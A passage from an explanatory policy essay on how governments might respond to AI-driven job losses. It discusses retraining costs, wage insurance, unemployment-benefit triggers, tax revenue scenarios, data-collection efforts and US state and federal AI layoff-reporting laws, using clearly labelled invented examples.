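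Three of his questions directly concern jobs. He asks whether AI removes the bottlenecks that hold back growth or only moves them to other tasks, whether employers will pay extra for good judgement instead of education, and how to measure skill when people can do a task without having learned it. The other five are about contracts, expert advice, consumer choice, innovation and trade.

None of the eight covers who should qualify for help after losing a job, or how a government would pay for it. Chandar's list of gaps is more useful to a labour minister, but Leigh's questions come up as soon as a government tries to design a policy. For example, if a trainee can pass a course by using a chatbot, an employer learns very little from her certificate.

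### Retraining

Many of the bills in Congress focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Economists know a fair amount about whether training works. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that the gains from one important US programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Courses in sales, services or social science probably don't raise pay. Technical and health courses tend to, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

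Nobody knows which jobs will grow. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* (2026) points out that standard labour statistics also poorly capture the jobs that new technologies create. Officials may therefore not notice a growing occupation until it is already large.

Suppose a government spends $50,000 on retraining one of our paralegals, and her new job pays $8,000 a year more than the work she would otherwise have found. The pay rise is invented, but the cost is the maximum in the scheme that most economists in the Karger survey supported. The new job has to last a little over six years for her extra pay to cover the cost, even ignoring the pay she gave up while studying. If AI takes over that job after three years, the government has spent $26,000 more than she gained, and she has to start again. If the same happened to 100,000 trainees, the loss would be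 $2.6 billion.

Officials therefore need to know which jobs will still exist in the mid-2030s, which is harder than knowing where the vacancies are today. They can rely less on that forecast by choosing training that pays off sooner, although some job changes, such as from paralegal to nurse, need longer training. A $5,000 course that raises pay by $3,000 a year repays its cost in under two years, so it matters much less if the forecast for 2035 is wrong. Tawil recommends trying out quick credentials and on-the-job training for roughly this reason.

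Students are making the same guess about their own careers. Undergraduate enrolment fell by 11 percent in computer science and 26 percent in computer programming in 2025, The Economist reports. If AI makes software so cheap that firms want far more of it, graduates in these subjects could be in short supply by 2029. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that governments that guess wrong could be unprepared for job losses or face a shortage of skilled people that slows the spread of AI.

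### Insurance for people who lose work to AI

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and then take a lower-paid one. If a paralegal earning $62,400 a year loses her job and finds another at $41,600, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay her $10,400 a year. Tawil cites research suggesting that wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of workers displaced by trade.

A scheme to help people who lose work to AI would need a way to identify them. Officials can use customs records to check whether a worker's industry faced more foreign competition, but nobody keeps a similar record of when AI tools take over tasks such as a paralegal's research.

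Governments could ask employers whether AI is causing layoffs, but the answers so far are hard to believe. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, according to figures from the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Since 2025 New York has asked firms that notify the state of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI is a reason for it. In the first year, no firm said it was. The two sources cover different layoffs, but it is hard to see how both could be right. Employers may be happier to mention AI to investors than to a labour department.

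Goldschlag expects employers to find it harder over time to separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else they changed after adopting it.

Suppose 100,000 office workers lose their jobs in a year, 20,000 of them because of AI. Employers correctly report half of those cases, and wrongly blame AI for a tenth of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Employer blames AI | Employer doesn't | Total |
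|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the job to AI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Lost it for another reason | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 |

The scheme would pay 18,000 people, 8,000 of them by mistake, and miss half of those it was meant for. The errors would probably grow once money was at stake, because workers would press employers to blame AI for layoffs. The scheme would also miss new graduates whom firms never hired, because they have no layoff to report.

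The simplest solution is to cover displaced workers regardless of the cause. If all 100,000 took the same pay cut as our paralegal, this would cost about $1.04 billion a year, compared with $208 million for covering only the 20,000 displaced by AI. The extra $832 million would go to the other 80,000, who lost just as much pay, but the government may not have the money.

A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would also extend unemployment benefits regardless of what caused the unemployment. Benefits could last up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill would also let more kinds of workers claim benefits.

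This avoids the question of who lost work to AI, but it makes the threshold important. At the 6 percent rate the median economist expects with rapid progress, the 52 weeks would not start, even if thousands of office workers had been looking for work for a year. Lawmakers need to know how long displaced office workers stay unemployed, and whether a national rate would show it. Economists could study both without determining what caused the layoffs.

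### Taxes and transfers in a rapid transition

If AI spread quickly, a government would need to know how much tax it could collect and how many people would need support. The usual tool is a tax-and-benefit model, which calculates what each household in a real sample would pay and receive under new rules. It works well for a small change in a tax rate because most people's jobs and earnings stay roughly the same, but in a rapid transition they would change.

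Economists have models in which earnings change. In Korinek's, wages can collapse while output grows rapidly. But these models describe simplified economies, not actual households with mortgages, pensions and part-time jobs. Economists lack a model that shows how changes in earnings would affect households like these.

Consider an invented country that taxes wages at 25 percent and income from capital, such as profits, at 15 percent:

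| | National income | Share going to workers | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $900 billion | Two-thirds | $195 billion |
| AI with strong growth | $1,080 billion | 45% | $211 billion |
| AI with weak growth | $945 billion | 45% | $184 billion |

Workers' share of income falls by the same amount in both AI cases, but the government can afford more support if growth is strong. If growth is weak, it collects less revenue just as more people need help. Economists disagree about how much growth AI will bring, so a finance ministry can't tell which case to plan for. Penn Wharton's preliminary deficit estimate doesn't help much because it assumes that AI will raise output only slightly.

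A large mistake would do harm whether the government did too much or too little. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost roughly $3 trillion a year. By the forecasts in the Karger survey, it would also lead more than five million people to leave the labour force, about half the loss economists expect from rapid AI progress. If the jobs hadn't disappeared, the government would have caused much of the problem it was trying to prevent. But if wages collapsed and the government had no plan, people like our paralegal could lose their homes while Congress debated tax rates.

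In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly proposed a smaller measure, a federal trust fund for workers, financed by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). If the payments rose with AI profits, the fund would grow fastest when AI was having the most effect, so it would depend less on a forecast. But someone would have to decide how much of a company's profit comes from AI, which is about as hard as deciding which layoffs AI caused.

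### Attempts to get better evidence

Better government data would help with all three decisions. In September 2025, more than 40 economists and other experts asked the US Labor Secretary for it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025). They included Acemoglu, Bernanke, former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen and Michael Strain of the conservative American Enterprise Institute. The signers said they disagreed about AI's effects and the right policy, but agreed on the need for data.

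They asked for a larger Current Population Survey, with extra questions on AI and entry-level work. The government last enlarged the survey in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households, and response rates have fallen a great deal over the past decade. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. If the survey can now detect a one-point rise in graduate unemployment, doubling the sample would let it detect a rise of about 0.7 points. Detecting a half-point rise would take four times as many households.

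Goldschlag suggests a cheaper approach, linking records the government already holds. State unemployment insurance records show where millions of people work and what they earn, but most leave out occupation, though Washington state has begun to require it. The Census Bureau also has survey data on which firms say they use AI. If it combined these records, economists could see whether firms that use AI hire fewer junior paralegals than firms that don't. That is close to the comparison needed to separate AI's effect from that of remote work. It wouldn't prove cause, but economists would have to guess much less from exposure scores.

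The US government has moved slowly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Department of Labor. In April 2026 an official said it would open in "the coming months" (FedScoop, 2026). The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes it as a research lab that will combine public and private data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that the hub also ask leading economists for regular forecasts, which would give officials something to plan with while they wait for better data. Britain's equivalent, the AI Economics Institute, depends on firms volunteering data.

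Congress has asked for more research, but not very firmly. In a statement attached to the 2026 budget, it "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's impact, including on job losses, according to a letter from nine senators published by Senator Young. The senators wanted federal agencies to do much more, including counting the hires, job postings and layoffs due to AI.

The two leaders of the NBER's measurement project also led a session at the American economists' annual meeting in January 2025. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics' *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises what the 40 participants discussed. It also warns of bias in research that uses firms' own data. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their records, published studies will make AI look less harmful than it is. By early December 2026, the NBER's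 website listed the project's leaders and funder but no results.

Several laws and bills would make employers report AI's effects. The table draws on Giella, Roll Call and the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | What employers report | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether AI is a reason for a mass layoff | In force since 2025 |
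| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | How AI affects their workforce and business practices | Awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs related to AI | Introduced in 2025, with a House version in June 2026 |
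| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Introduced in December 2025, Senate hearing in July 2026 |

Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

Most of these rules would count layoffs, so they would miss a law firm that stops replacing juniors who leave. California's law, however, orders a study of AI's effect on hiring. New York's experience also suggests that the rules won't produce much unless they define what counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until then "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

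### Acting before the evidence is in

Better research might not change policy very much. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance stop taking new workers in 2022 despite evidence that it raised earnings, so a lack of studies was hardly the reason. The size of the Current Population Survey depends mostly on funding. Many policies would also be useful whatever AI does to jobs. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports that the workforce researcher Rachel Lipson called for measures that would help people early in their careers even if the AI shock turns out to be limited.

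Acting early on weak evidence has its own risks. A retraining fund guided by an unreliable exposure ranking could send much of its money to the wrong occupations, and a tax or benefit is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. These are good reasons to follow Cochrane's advice to wait, at least on large policies.

The missing research is a weaker reason to put off preparation. In an invented example, it costs $200 million to test a wage insurance scheme and build the system that would pay it. There is a 5 percent chance that a million people lose their jobs to AI within a few years, and having the scheme ready would spare each of them $10,000 worth of hardship, such as missed rent and debt. Being ready would be worth $500 million on average (0.05 × 1 million × $10,000), more than twice its cost, and preparing would pay off at any probability above 2 percent. The same calculation for a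 basic income, at $3 trillion a year, would come out very differently.

So the answer depends on how likely mass displacement is, how much a policy costs and how easily a government can reverse it. Better data and small trials are worth paying for under almost any forecast, which is why Tawil recommends them. Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's bill want to go further. In Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who used to build internet platforms, says he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did".

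Governments could also pass a law now that takes effect only if conditions get bad enough, as Wyden's bill does for benefits. Tawil wants researchers to identify the thresholds. This seems like one of the most useful things economists could do soon, because they can test possible thresholds on old data. For example, they could check whether the share of office workers unemployed for more than six months would have crossed a given level early in past recessions but not in normal years. Past recessions may be a poor guide to AI, but they are a better basis for a threshold than picking a round number.

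There is little time for new research if policymakers keep to their schedules. *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a bipartisan task force set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chip company NVIDIA published 19 recommendations on 2 December 2026, and urged governments, employers and others to design or implement them within 12 to 24 months if possible. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former House speaker Paul Ryan, plans to write policy playbooks for several possible AI futures within a year. A paper submitted to a leading journal today will probably still be awaiting acceptance when both periods end, so these groups will have to rely on working papers, company data and whatever records the statistical agencies can link in time.
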